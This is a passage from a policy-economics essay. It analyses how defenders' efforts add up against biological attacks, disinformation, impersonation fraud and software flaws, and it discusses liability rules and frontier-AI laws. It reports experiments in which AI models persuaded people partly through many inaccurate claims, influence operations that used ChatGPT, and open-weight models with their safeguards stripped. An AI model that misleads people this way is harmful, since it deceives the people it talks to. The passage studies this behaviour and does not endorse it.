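Suppose nine regions would each notice a local outbreak after 10 days, and a tenth would need 60. If outbreaks are equally likely to start in any region, the average delay is 15 days. When an outbreak starts in the tenth region, better testing in the other nine helps only after infected travelers reach them. If travelers arrive after 20 days and the receiving region takes 10 more days to notice, the delay falls from 60 days to 30. The other regions partly make up for the weak one, so this part of surveillance is a weaker-link problem. The warning helps everyone only if the region that notices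 the outbreak tells the others, much as a takedown company's list helps other banks only if the company shares it.

Protective equipment and clean air are mostly total-effort defenses. Suppose each infected person in a city infects 1.5 others on average, and air filters cut transmission by 60% in any building that has them. If all transmission happens indoors and is spread evenly among the buildings, the outbreak starts to shrink once 56% of them have filters. It doesn't matter much which buildings have them, and no single owner can ruin the result. The remaining owners can free ride, but they have some reason to install filters because filters also protect a building's own occupants.

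Essential services are an exception. If everyone at a power company has good masks except the few operators who keep the grid running, the whole city can lose electricity when those operators fall ill. Eradicating a disease worldwide is also a weakest-link problem, because a single country where it persists can reinfect the others, whereas a city can end an outbreak with filters in 56% of its buildings.

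### When one success could kill millions

A natural objection is that averages are misleading when one engineered pandemic could kill millions. It may then seem irresponsible to accept an 80% target for suppliers or to take comfort in a low chance of success per attempt. On this view, no gap is tolerable, so all of biological defense is in effect a weakest-link problem.

Small risks add up. If each attempt independently has a 0.16% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 15% chance of producing at least one success.

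But greater harm makes protection more valuable at each barrier without changing how defenders' efforts combine. In the earlier total-effort model, if the possible harm is a thousand times as great, the best level of protection rises by ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units, which halves the attacker's chance of success about ten more times.

Barriers in series can share those ten halvings. For example, screening could provide six, AI safeguards two and police work two. Each halving should come from wherever it costs least. But within the materials barrier, the six halvings have to come mainly from the suppliers that screen badly or not at all, however much is at stake.

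Relying on averages can be dangerous when defenders are unsure whether a barrier still works. Suppose they believe that only 1% of attackers have the necessary laboratory skill, and that attackers have a 20% chance of getting past each of the other three barriers. An attempt then has a 0.008% chance of success. If AI has removed the skill barrier, the chance is 0.8%. If defenders think there is a 10% chance that this has happened, that possibility accounts for more than 90% of the total risk. Improving DNA screening can therefore be worthwhile even if a lack of skill would probably stop nearly every attacker.

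## Is defense against disinformation a weakest-link problem?

One engineered virus could kill millions of people, but one false post usually changes few minds. Disinformation is false or misleading material that somebody spreads on purpose, and it does most of its harm by reaching many people and influencing some of them. The harm is roughly

harm = e₁b₁ + e₂b₂ + … + eₙbₙ

where e is the number of times a person sees the material and b is how much each exposure changes that person's beliefs or behavior. A platform that removes some of the exposures removes part of the sum, so defense is close to total effort.

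Suppose a campaign would get 10 million views in total across three platforms, and one view in 1,000 persuades somebody. Without any defense, the campaign persuades 10,000 people. If each platform removes half of the campaign's views on it, the campaign persuades 5,000. The table shows what happens if only one platform then changes its policy.

| Platform | Views without any defense | People persuaded if this platform removes nothing | People persuaded if it removes everything |
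|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 million | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Medium | 3 million | 6,500 | 3,500 |
| Small | 1 million | 5,500 | 4,500 |

If the small platform does nothing, the campaign persuades 500 more people, but the large platform can make up for this by removing 60% of its views instead of 50%. In a weakest-link problem, the small platform's lapse would have undone the work of the other two platforms. Free riding is still a problem, as it is under any total-effort rule.

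### How much can AI change someone's mind?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion appeared in *Science* in 2025. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

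A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with facts or claims that looked like facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, with 30% of the model's claims inaccurate.

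Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of producing so many claims, but a propagandist still has little reason to care about the truth.

Safeguards on the leading models wouldn't prevent this kind of persuasion, because extra training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

A follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The models beat champion debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, so it seems to come from how much information they can deliver. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether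 they felt that their partner had lied was barely related to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

In September 2026, the team asked the participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

If each conversation moves a participant's opinion by 12.9 points, about one adult in thirteen would have to take part to move a country's average opinion by one point. For a one-point change to remain months later, more than half of all adults would have to take part.

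Getting that many people to listen is the hard part. The 2026 conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants earned about £12 an hour, so each conversation cost about £2.80 in participant pay alone. A propagandist would have to find people willing to give that time for free. Opinions about famous politicians may also be harder to move than opinions about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her.

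### Reach can matter more than persuasiveness

The number of people a message reaches varies far more than its effect on each of them. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that research has focused too much on the effect per person.

In a 2024 *Science* study, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured both factors for Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines. They compared posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged posts that still made vaccines look dangerous. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* gives as examples a false post about tracking microchips in the vaccine and an accurate article about a healthy young person who died after vaccination.

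According to MIT Sloan (2024), the unflagged material was less persuasive than the flagged posts but much more widely seen. Credible mainstream outlets published most of it, and ScienceAlert reports that people viewed it hundreds of millions of times. Allen and colleagues estimate that the unflagged material did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as the flagged posts. If a flagged post had four times the effect per view, for example, the unflagged material would need 184 times as many views to have 46 times the total effect.

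By this estimate, deleting every flagged post that people still saw would have reduced the combined effect by only about 2%. Fact-checking could still be useful, because if flagging a post kept people from seeing it, the estimate counts only the remaining harm, much as breach records leave out the attacks that a barrier stopped.

Most of the unflagged articles weren't disinformation, and a platform that removed accurate news would do a different kind of damage. But a propagandist can exploit the same effect by promoting true but misleading stories, which fact-checkers won't flag as false.

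### Fake accounts and fake journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. As Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Iranian operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. They also invented seven journalists and pitched articles to editors. About a dozen outlets, including one with almost two million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of these articles.

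Follower counts don't measure readership, though. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Even so, OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

AI did help. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the articles read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also reports that one of the fake journalists posted on the American news site Daily Kos, in its community section, where anyone can publish without prior review.

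A propagandist can try many outlets and needs only one careless editor to get published. But that outlet reaches only its own readers, so unless others repeat the story, the total harm is still the sum of the harm done through each outlet.

The Russian operation shows how a story can spread from one weak point. Its operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Deceiving a single school was enough, because a Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, a Polish outlet picked it up, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed an entry ban for Bandera's supporters. The operators' claims deserve some caution, since OpenAI found that they took credit for other events they hadn't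 caused.

OpenAI rates the impact of campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. According to CyberScoop, it gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. These ratings partly reflect fact-checks and official denials, which show that people in authority noticed a story but not how many others believed it. Even an elaborate campaign may reach few people. Another Russian front, which OpenAI had exposed in August, had a website full of copied academic work and its own index of national sovereignty, but it seems to have reached relatively few people.

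### When removed content moves elsewhere

Total effort describes the defense well only if content that one platform removes doesn't simply reach the same audience on another. In the example with three platforms, suppose the large one removes all 6 million of its views. If a quarter of them reappear on the small platform, the removal still eliminates 4.5 million. If all of them reappear there, the removal doesn't reduce total views, and the least careful platform sets the level of protection.

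How much reappears probably depends on whether people were looking for the content. Someone who sees a fake video while scrolling is unlikely to search for it elsewhere after a platform deletes it. Members of a group devoted to the claim may well follow it to a new platform, but many of them already believe it. So the platforms' efforts should mostly add up for content that people come across by accident, while defense against content with a loyal following is closer to a weakest-link problem.

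Propagandists themselves can also move between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other AI models. A platform that bans an operation may also lose sight of it. The operation keeps its skills and only has to rebuild its audience.

### How many exposures does it take?

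The formula for harm also assumes that each exposure has the same effect on a person. If the first one does all the work, or if nothing happens until the third, the rule changes. Suppose somebody uses three platforms, and each has an independent 50% chance of showing them a false claim. Their chance of believing it depends on how many exposures it takes:

| Exposures needed | All three platforms remove half | One removes everything, the others half |
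|---|---|---|
| One | 87.5% | 75% |
| Two | 50% | 25% |
| Three | 12.5% | 0% |

One careful platform can't do much for a person who also uses two careless ones if a single exposure is enough to mislead them, because the platforms are then alternative routes. The careful platform protects the person completely if it takes exposure on all three to mislead them, because the platforms are then barriers in series.

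One exposure to a forged recording may be enough. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the Russian operators released a fake audio clip of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it, but if such a clip came out just before an election, there might not be time for a denial.

If a forged recording of a candidate reaches 500,000 voters at once and persuades 1% of them to stay home, the candidate loses 5,000 votes. If corrections then win back half of the remaining lost voters each day, about 80 are still lost after six days, but 2,500 are still lost after one. A candidate with a lead of 2,000 votes would survive a forgery that came out six days before the election, but would lose the election if it came out the day before. Persuasion also fades over months, but that is too slow to help when the vote is days away.

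Even in this case, the small platform isn't necessarily the weak link. If the voters heard the recording on the three platforms in the same proportions as before, the large or the medium platform could have prevented the candidate's loss by blocking it, but the small one couldn't have. The platforms' efforts still add up to a number of votes, but now a small difference in that number can decide the election.

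### One deceived employee

Impersonation fraud is the clearest weakest-link problem in this area. A criminal who uses AI to imitate a chief executive's voice or writing style needs to convince only one person at the company who can send money.

Suppose 200 employees can approve payments, a criminal tries to trick all of them, and each has an independent 1% chance of being fooled. The chance that at least one is fooled is 87%. Training that halves each employee's risk lowers it only to 63%. If the company lets just five people approve payments, the chance drops to about 5%. If all 200 can still approve payments but a second person has to confirm each one by calling a known number, and this check catches 90% of the frauds, the chance that a fraud succeeds is 18%.

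The company therefore gains more from closing routes or adding a barrier than from making everyone somewhat more careful. Across many companies, the total loss is the sum of each company's losses, because one company's mistake doesn't lose another company's money.

### Labels and fact-checks

Some cameras and editing programs can attach a label that shows where a picture came from. The label helps directly when it is present, but a forger will leave it off, so people also have to know what to make of a picture without one. Take 1,000 pictures, of which 900 are genuine and 100 are unlabeled forgeries:

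| Genuine pictures with a label | Share of unlabeled pictures that are forged |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 95% | 69% |

When few pictures carry a label, a missing label means almost nothing. Each camera maker that joins helps more than the one before, as with DNA suppliers that screen their orders. Platforms also have to keep and display the labels. If half of all pictures get a label and only half of the platforms show it, viewers see it on about a quarter of the pictures.

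Labels that mark content as AI-generated have a different weakness, because a propagandist can choose a tool that doesn't add them. Even when labels are present, they may have little effect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. That makes sense for a political argument, which can be just as good whoever wrote it. A label on a forged recording could matter much more, since the recording persuades only people who think it is real.

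Fact-checking is closer to a best-shot problem, because every platform can use the result of a single investigation. In March 2026, for example, Lupa Media investigated a TikTok video with the false claim that Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. Every platform could also use the same tool to detect forgeries, but forgers can test their work against any public tool. Its makers may therefore do better to share it only with platforms and newsrooms.

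Each party still has to act on a shared discovery. After OpenAI exposed the fake Iranian journalists, the Middle East Monitor took down their author pages. It had run at least 21 of their articles, by NBC News' count. The fake journalist's posts on Daily Kos were still up when NPR published its story.

### Are the fears overblown?

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) think that fears about AI and political persuasion are likely to be exaggerated. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news, and AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. The experiments offer considerable support for this view, since the persuasive effects fade and depend on long conversations that few people may want to have. The poor performance of the Iranian comments also supports it.

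The opposing view is that small effects accumulate, but nobody has shown that they do, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research. If every conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these effects added up, ten would have one of 19 points, more than the immediate effect of a single conversation. A study of 845 people described by the Harvard Chan School gives a reason to doubt this. Repeated messages about climate change increased support for action among people already inclined to trust scientific authority but reduced it among those who weren't, so for some people repetition can work against the propagandist.

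False claims could also accumulate in AI systems. The researcher Osmanović Thunström warned the fact-checking network SEE Check that AI assistants will treat a claim as fact if it is repeated often enough in the data. Such claims would reach people despite the shortage of attention, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics.

If Nyhan and colleagues are right, defense against mass persuasion still depends on total effort, but the total harm at stake is small, so another round of deletions on every platform would prevent little of it. Defenders would do better to prepare for the exceptions, such as forgeries just before a vote and fraud inside companies. If small effects do accumulate, steady work by the largest platforms matters most, and a lapse on a small platform is still tolerable.

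AI assistants would then count among the largest platforms. A person who asks only one assistant about politics depends on its developer to keep planted claims out of its answers, whatever other developers do. The total harm from such claims would still be the sum of the harm across all users, but a single developer with several hundred million users could account for much of it.

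## Who should pay for defense, and who should be liable?

An AI developer with several hundred million users can prevent a lot of harm, but it bears only a small part of that harm. A government can give it a reason to do more by charging it for the harm, paying for the extra effort, or setting a minimum it must meet. Which of these works best depends on the aggregation rule.

### Shared funds for total effort and best shot

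Under total effort, the ten equal hospitals stop at a total of 2.30 instead of 4.61, because each gets only a tenth of the benefit of its own effort. If they set up a common fund that pays nine tenths of the cost of any hospital's effort, a unit of effort costs a hospital 0.1 instead of 1. Each hospital then wants the total to reach ln(10/0.1), which is 4.61.

Under best shot, the fund should pay a single provider, because separate efforts don't add up. Without a fund, the one hospital that does the work gets a payoff of 6.7, and each free rider gets 9.0. If all ten split the cost of a provider who supplies 4.61, each gets 9.44, so even the former free riders gain. But a hospital that stays out while the other nine pay gets 9.89, so a voluntary fund may fail. The provider also has to share its results with everyone, unlike the takedown companies that kept separate lists of fake banking sites.

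If the candidates are all alike, somebody still has to choose the provider. Arce and Sandler borrow the term "curse of symmetry" for this problem. In one of their examples, two identical countries each decide at random whether to contribute, and a quarter of the time neither does. Each country gets an average payoff of 1.5. If a coin toss that both can see decides which one contributes, the average rises to 2. A government or an industry body can replace the coin toss by naming the provider in advance.

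### Paying the reluctant defender

In a weakest-link problem, money helps only if it raises the lowest effort. If nine hospitals have v = 10 and a clinic has v = 2, everyone stops at an effort of 0.69. Raising all ten to 2.22 makes the clinic 0.74 worse off and the nine hospitals 21.5 better off in total. If each hospital also pays the clinic 0.10, the clinic ends up 0.16 better off than it was at 0.69, and each hospital still gains about 2.3.

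The payment has to depend on the clinic's effort, because the clinic could keep an unconditional payment and leave its effort at 0.69. The nine hospitals could withhold payment until an inspection confirms an effort of 2.22. Or they could cover a share of the clinic's costs, but they would have to cover 78% for the clinic to choose 2.22 on its own. That share would cost them 1.74, which is more than twice the clinic's loss but only about 8% of what they gain.

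Each of the nine hospitals gains 2.39, so it would be worthwhile for any one of them to pay the whole subsidy. That makes the subsidy a best-shot problem, and each hospital may wait for another to pay. Subsidizing reluctant defenders also gives the others a reason to pretend to be reluctant, which Arce and Sandler leave out of their model. A funder can reduce the problem by basing payments on something hard to fake, such as a clinic's size or budget.

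### When money is not enough

A clinic may be willing to install patches but have nobody who knows how. Money won't help much if it can't hire anyone, so the other hospitals may have to do the work for it or move its records to a system they maintain.

Some weak defenders act in bad faith. A hosting company that earns money from criminals will want to be paid at least that much to turn them away, and may ask for more next year. Cutting the company off is then better, if the other defenders can do it. Cutting off the clinic would also work. Once separated, the nine hospitals would choose an effort level of 2.30 and the clinic 0.69, for a combined payoff of 60.6, slightly more than the 59.8 they could reach together at 2.22. Keeping the clinic connected and raising its effort is therefore better only if the connection is worth at least 0.8 to the group, which it probably is for hospitals that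 treat the same patients.

Sometimes nobody knows whom to pay or punish. An anonymous user can post a copy of an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and the copy remains available even if the police later find that person. Defenders then have to spend money on protections that don't depend on the model, such as patches and intruder detection.

### Who should be liable?

Varian works out what liability should look like under total effort with two parties. Suppose party 1 can reduce the risk at the lower cost, c₁. It is then best for party 1 to do all the work, up to the point where (v₁ + v₂) P′(F) = c₁. Left alone, party 1 ignores v₂ and stops too early. Varian's remedy is a fine of v₂, equal to the other party's loss, whenever the system fails. Party 1's payoff becomes

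v₁ P(F) − v₂ [1 − P(F)] − c₁ x₁

A little more effort now raises this payoff at the rate (v₁ + v₂) P′(F) − c₁, which reaches zero exactly at the optimum. (Varian's printed formula has a plus sign before the fine, but the result requires a minus.)

In the earlier example, a software maintainer has v = 2 and c = 0.5, and a hospital has v = 10 and c = 1. Without liability, the hospital provides all the protection at a cost of 2.30, and P is 0.90. If the maintainer must pay a fine of 10 for each failure, it provides 3.18 units, which raises P to 0.96 and lowers the total cost to 1.59.

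But the fine also cuts the maintainer's payoff from 1.80 to −0.09. A company that sells the software can raise its price to cover the loss, while an unpaid volunteer can quit. If the hospital instead paid the maintainer's whole cost of 1.59, the hospital's payoff would rise from 6.7 to 8.0, and the maintainer would be slightly better off too. So fines suit profitable companies and payments suit volunteers, even where both produce the same effort.

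It also matters who receives the money. Under strict liability, a party pays the victim for the harm however careful it was, so a victim who expects full compensation has no reason to make any effort. In Varian's model, this isn't a problem under total effort, because the higher-cost party shouldn't make any effort anyway.

Full liability removes the defense in a weakest-link problem. If one hospital has to compensate another fully, the second gets 10 whether or not the system holds. It therefore does nothing, and the lowest effort is zero. Making both parties liable to each other doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a hospital with v = 10 shares a network with a clinic with v = 2. After a failure, the hospital receives 10 and pays 2, so it acts as if protection were worth only 2 to it. The clinic now acts as if protection were worth 10, so the hospital has replaced it as the party with less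 reason to invest in defense.

A fine paid to the state has the opposite defect. Each party would count both parties' losses but only its own costs, so both would be willing to go up to 2.48, which is above their joint optimum of 1.79.

Varian therefore recommends a due-care standard for weakest-link problems, a level of effort above which a defender is not liable for harm. A court sets the standard at the optimum, x*, where

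(v₁ + v₂) P′(x*) = c₁ + c₂

If the system fails, a party below the standard has to pay the other's loss, while a party that meets it owes nothing. Suppose the hospital meets the standard of 1.79. As long as the clinic falls short, a little more effort is worth at least c₁ + c₂ to it and costs only c₂, so it keeps increasing its effort. It stops at 1.79 because more effort wouldn't raise the minimum. Less protective equilibria can still exist, but Varian notes that a legal standard gives everyone the same level to aim for. The groups in Vienna also did far better when they knew exactly how much was enough.

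A due-care standard also works under total effort, but a court needs to know more to set one. It has to estimate the damage, as it would for a fine, and also determine how much care was worth taking. That may be feasible for patching, where a court can compare a hospital's delay with delays at similar hospitals. It is much harder for AI safeguards, because the models and the attacks change within months.

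Liability also fails if the careless party can't pay. In the group of ten, a clinic that fell short of 2.22 would owe the others 90 after a failure. But if it had only 2 to lose before going bankrupt, it would do slightly better to stop at 1.39 and take the risk, which would lower P from 0.89 to 0.75. Large payments are also a problem because, as Varian warns, each failure could attract many plaintiffs seeking as much compensation as possible.

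### Five kinds of global public good

Courts and taxes work less well between countries, because no world government can impose them. The economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods into five kinds in his book *Why Cooperate?* AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduced his classification:

| Kind | Supply depends on | Example | Shared funding needed? | Hard to enforce? |
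|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort | Asteroid defense | Yes, if countries provide it together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Disease eradication | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort | Slowing climate change | Yes, with rich countries helping poorer ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
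| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No | No, but enough countries must join |

Mutual restraint matters for AI misuse because a developer can protect people by not releasing the weights of a dangerous model. One release by anybody ends that protection, just as one failure does in a weakest-link problem, but the remedy is different. A clinic with no security staff needs help to defend itself. A developer can keep its weights private without help, but somebody has to make sure that it gives up the users and prestige a release would bring.

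AI Impacts applied Barrett's scheme to a future in which governments develop superintelligent AI. It classed the technical work of making such a system safe as a single best effort, and judged that at least one country would probably attempt it if there were no race. It classed refraining from seizing the benefits for one country or group as mutual restraint. The analysis didn't cover development led by companies or classify defenses against criminals who misuse AI.

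Blomquist and colleagues covered safety more broadly but used only three of the five kinds. They classified the joint development of safety standards as aggregate effort, and basic monitoring in every country where people develop or use AI as weakest link. They classified breakthroughs, such as better methods of formal verification (mathematically proving that a system meets its specification), as best shot.

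In discussing aggregate effort, they also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. That seems closer to a weakest-link problem, because one lax country is enough if a developer can serve the whole world from there.

Blomquist and colleagues left the classification of transparency and monitoring to future research. The answer probably depends on what the monitoring is for. If a developer monitors its users to ban attackers, the protection is close to weakest link wherever attackers can switch to another model that meets their needs. If it publishes the new attack methods it discovers, each developer's findings add to what the others know, which is closer to total effort.

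### Laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all regulate frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All three reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) lists the main ones in California as managing catastrophic risks under a written protocol, publishing transparency reports and reporting critical incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Only Illinois requires independent audits, every year from 2028, as the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

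New York originally defined large developers by their spending instead of their revenue. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the old test, which covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single model and more than $100 million in total. A startup that had spent $200 million on training and earned $50 million a year would have counted as large under that test, but doesn't under the new one.

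Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, smaller developers of frontier models still have to publish basic information about each new model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. The law doesn't cover companies that only host other developers' models or build products on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. So a small company could release a dangerous open-weight model without facing these penalties, and a company that only rents the model out would have no duties under the law.

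Even for large developers, the penalties are far smaller than Varian's fine. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. To count as a catastrophe under the law, an event must kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The maximum penalty for a first violation is therefore a thousandth of the property damage threshold.

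New York can penalize a large developer for failing to publish or report what it should, for misleading the public, or for not following its own safety framework, but not for causing harm itself. The developer writes that framework, so it partly chooses the standard it has to meet. The law gives victims no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights intact, so a court could still hold a developer to an ordinary due-care standard.

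The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would instead shield a developer from liability for critical harms if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that had published both documents would not be liable for harms it caused through carelessness short of recklessness. In Varian's model, a standard below the optimum removes the reason to reach it.

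The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering the weakest party because its duties for general-purpose models don't depend on revenue. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate other models. The Act exempts open-weight models from some duties, but not from those for systemic risk.

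### A promise from six companies

On September 29, 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee overseeing all three. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

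The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

These layers could catch a lot of mistakes inside the six companies, as long as the auditors don't all rely on the same information from management. The weakest-link problem lies with developers outside the accord. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, and neither did the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, whose open-weight models anyone can download and alter. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could help outside developers if the six publish what they learn.

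### Should small developers be exempt?

One argument for thresholds is that few developers can build the most capable models, so a regulator can examine each developer closely. Only a handful of models are above 10²⁶ operations today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The same developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, so rules for them protect people during the months before others catch up. Many attackers also seem to use well-known models even when less guarded ones would do.

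Compliance also costs small firms more in proportion to their size. If an audit and the staff to prepare for it cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million would spend 20%. A rule that drives small firms out would leave the market to the largest firms and might not make anyone safer.

The argument against using revenue is that it measures what a company can afford rather than what its model can do. Revenue is especially misleading for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away may earn very little from it. The number of models above the compute threshold is also expected to grow. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The findings of a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly state that models from smaller companies,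 or from behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and could require further legislation.

The thresholds are reasonable for duties whose cost doesn't depend much on a company's size, such as yearly audits and board committees. They make much less sense for deciding which models to check for the ability to help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital. Every developer whose models are close to having that ability could have them tested briefly before releasing their weights, and only those whose models exceed a set danger level would face heavier duties. If a test cost $500,000, again an invented figure, a public fund could test 200 models for $100 million. The largest developers could pay into that fund, since they can afford it and would no longer lose business to competitors who skip the tests. This combines a minimum standard with help for developers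 who would struggle to meet it, which is the policy implied by the weakest-link model.

A test in one country still wouldn't bind everybody. Crowell & Moring point out that the state laws apply to any developer whose models users in those states can access, wherever the developer is based. But a state can't easily collect a penalty from a foreign company that has no office or assets there. For such developers, access to a large market is probably a stronger incentive than a fine, as it was for the German DNA supplier that improved its screening to keep its American customers.

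### Who pays for the patches?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses a different weak point, the software that attackers break into. Once its main duties apply, companies of any size that sell software or connected devices in the EU will have to fix security flaws and provide updates throughout a support period. They will also have to check the open-source components they use, report any flaws they find to the maintainers, and share the code for any fixes they write. The law doesn't cover volunteers who develop software without selling it. Nonprofit foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines.

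This fits the example of the maintainer and the hospital quite well. The company that earns money from the software has the legal duty, and the volunteer doesn't have to choose between a fine and quitting. Sharing the code for a repair also lets every user benefit from it. The law can't make customers install the update, but it does push companies toward automatic updates.

It doesn't pay maintainers for reviewing all those fixes either. Maintainers were releasing only about 23 patches a week for the flaws Anthropic reported in 2026, and Anthropic is one of many sources. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system's core, complained that its private security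 list had become almost unmanageable because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

Paying people to find flaws can add to maintainers' workload. The curl project stopped paying for security reports in January 2026, after a flood of low-quality AI-generated submissions. Each report took its sender very little effort, but a maintainer had to read it. Paying for tested patches instead would attract fewer submissions and save maintainers more work.

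By Poireault's count, companies and foundations announced at least five projects to help secure open-source software within about two months in 2026. They include Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, and Akrites, from the Linux Foundation. In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a program to build a clearinghouse for reported flaws. A clearinghouse suits a best-shot problem because it can merge duplicate reports and assign each flaw to one team. If five projects each wrote a patch for the same flaw, four of the patches would be wasted, but the projects' efforts add up if they divide the software among themselves.

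These projects don't all aim at the weakest components. Lightwell aims to serve Red Hat's business customers, and another project serves the financial sector. Large customers use many obscure components, so some help will reach projects maintained by a single overworked volunteer. But a component that matters mostly to small clinics and charities has no rich customer to pay for securing it.

A compulsory levy could fill that gap. New York already charges large AI developers a proportional share of the cost of administering the RAISE Act. Software companies could contribute to maintenance in the same way. If 1,000 companies sell products that contain the same component, charging each $500 a year would raise $500,000, enough to employ a few engineers. No single company would have a good reason to spend that much on a component its competitors also use. The fund should start with components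 that have many users and few maintainers, and it should let the maintainers choose whom to hire, because they have to trust the new hires with the power to release code.
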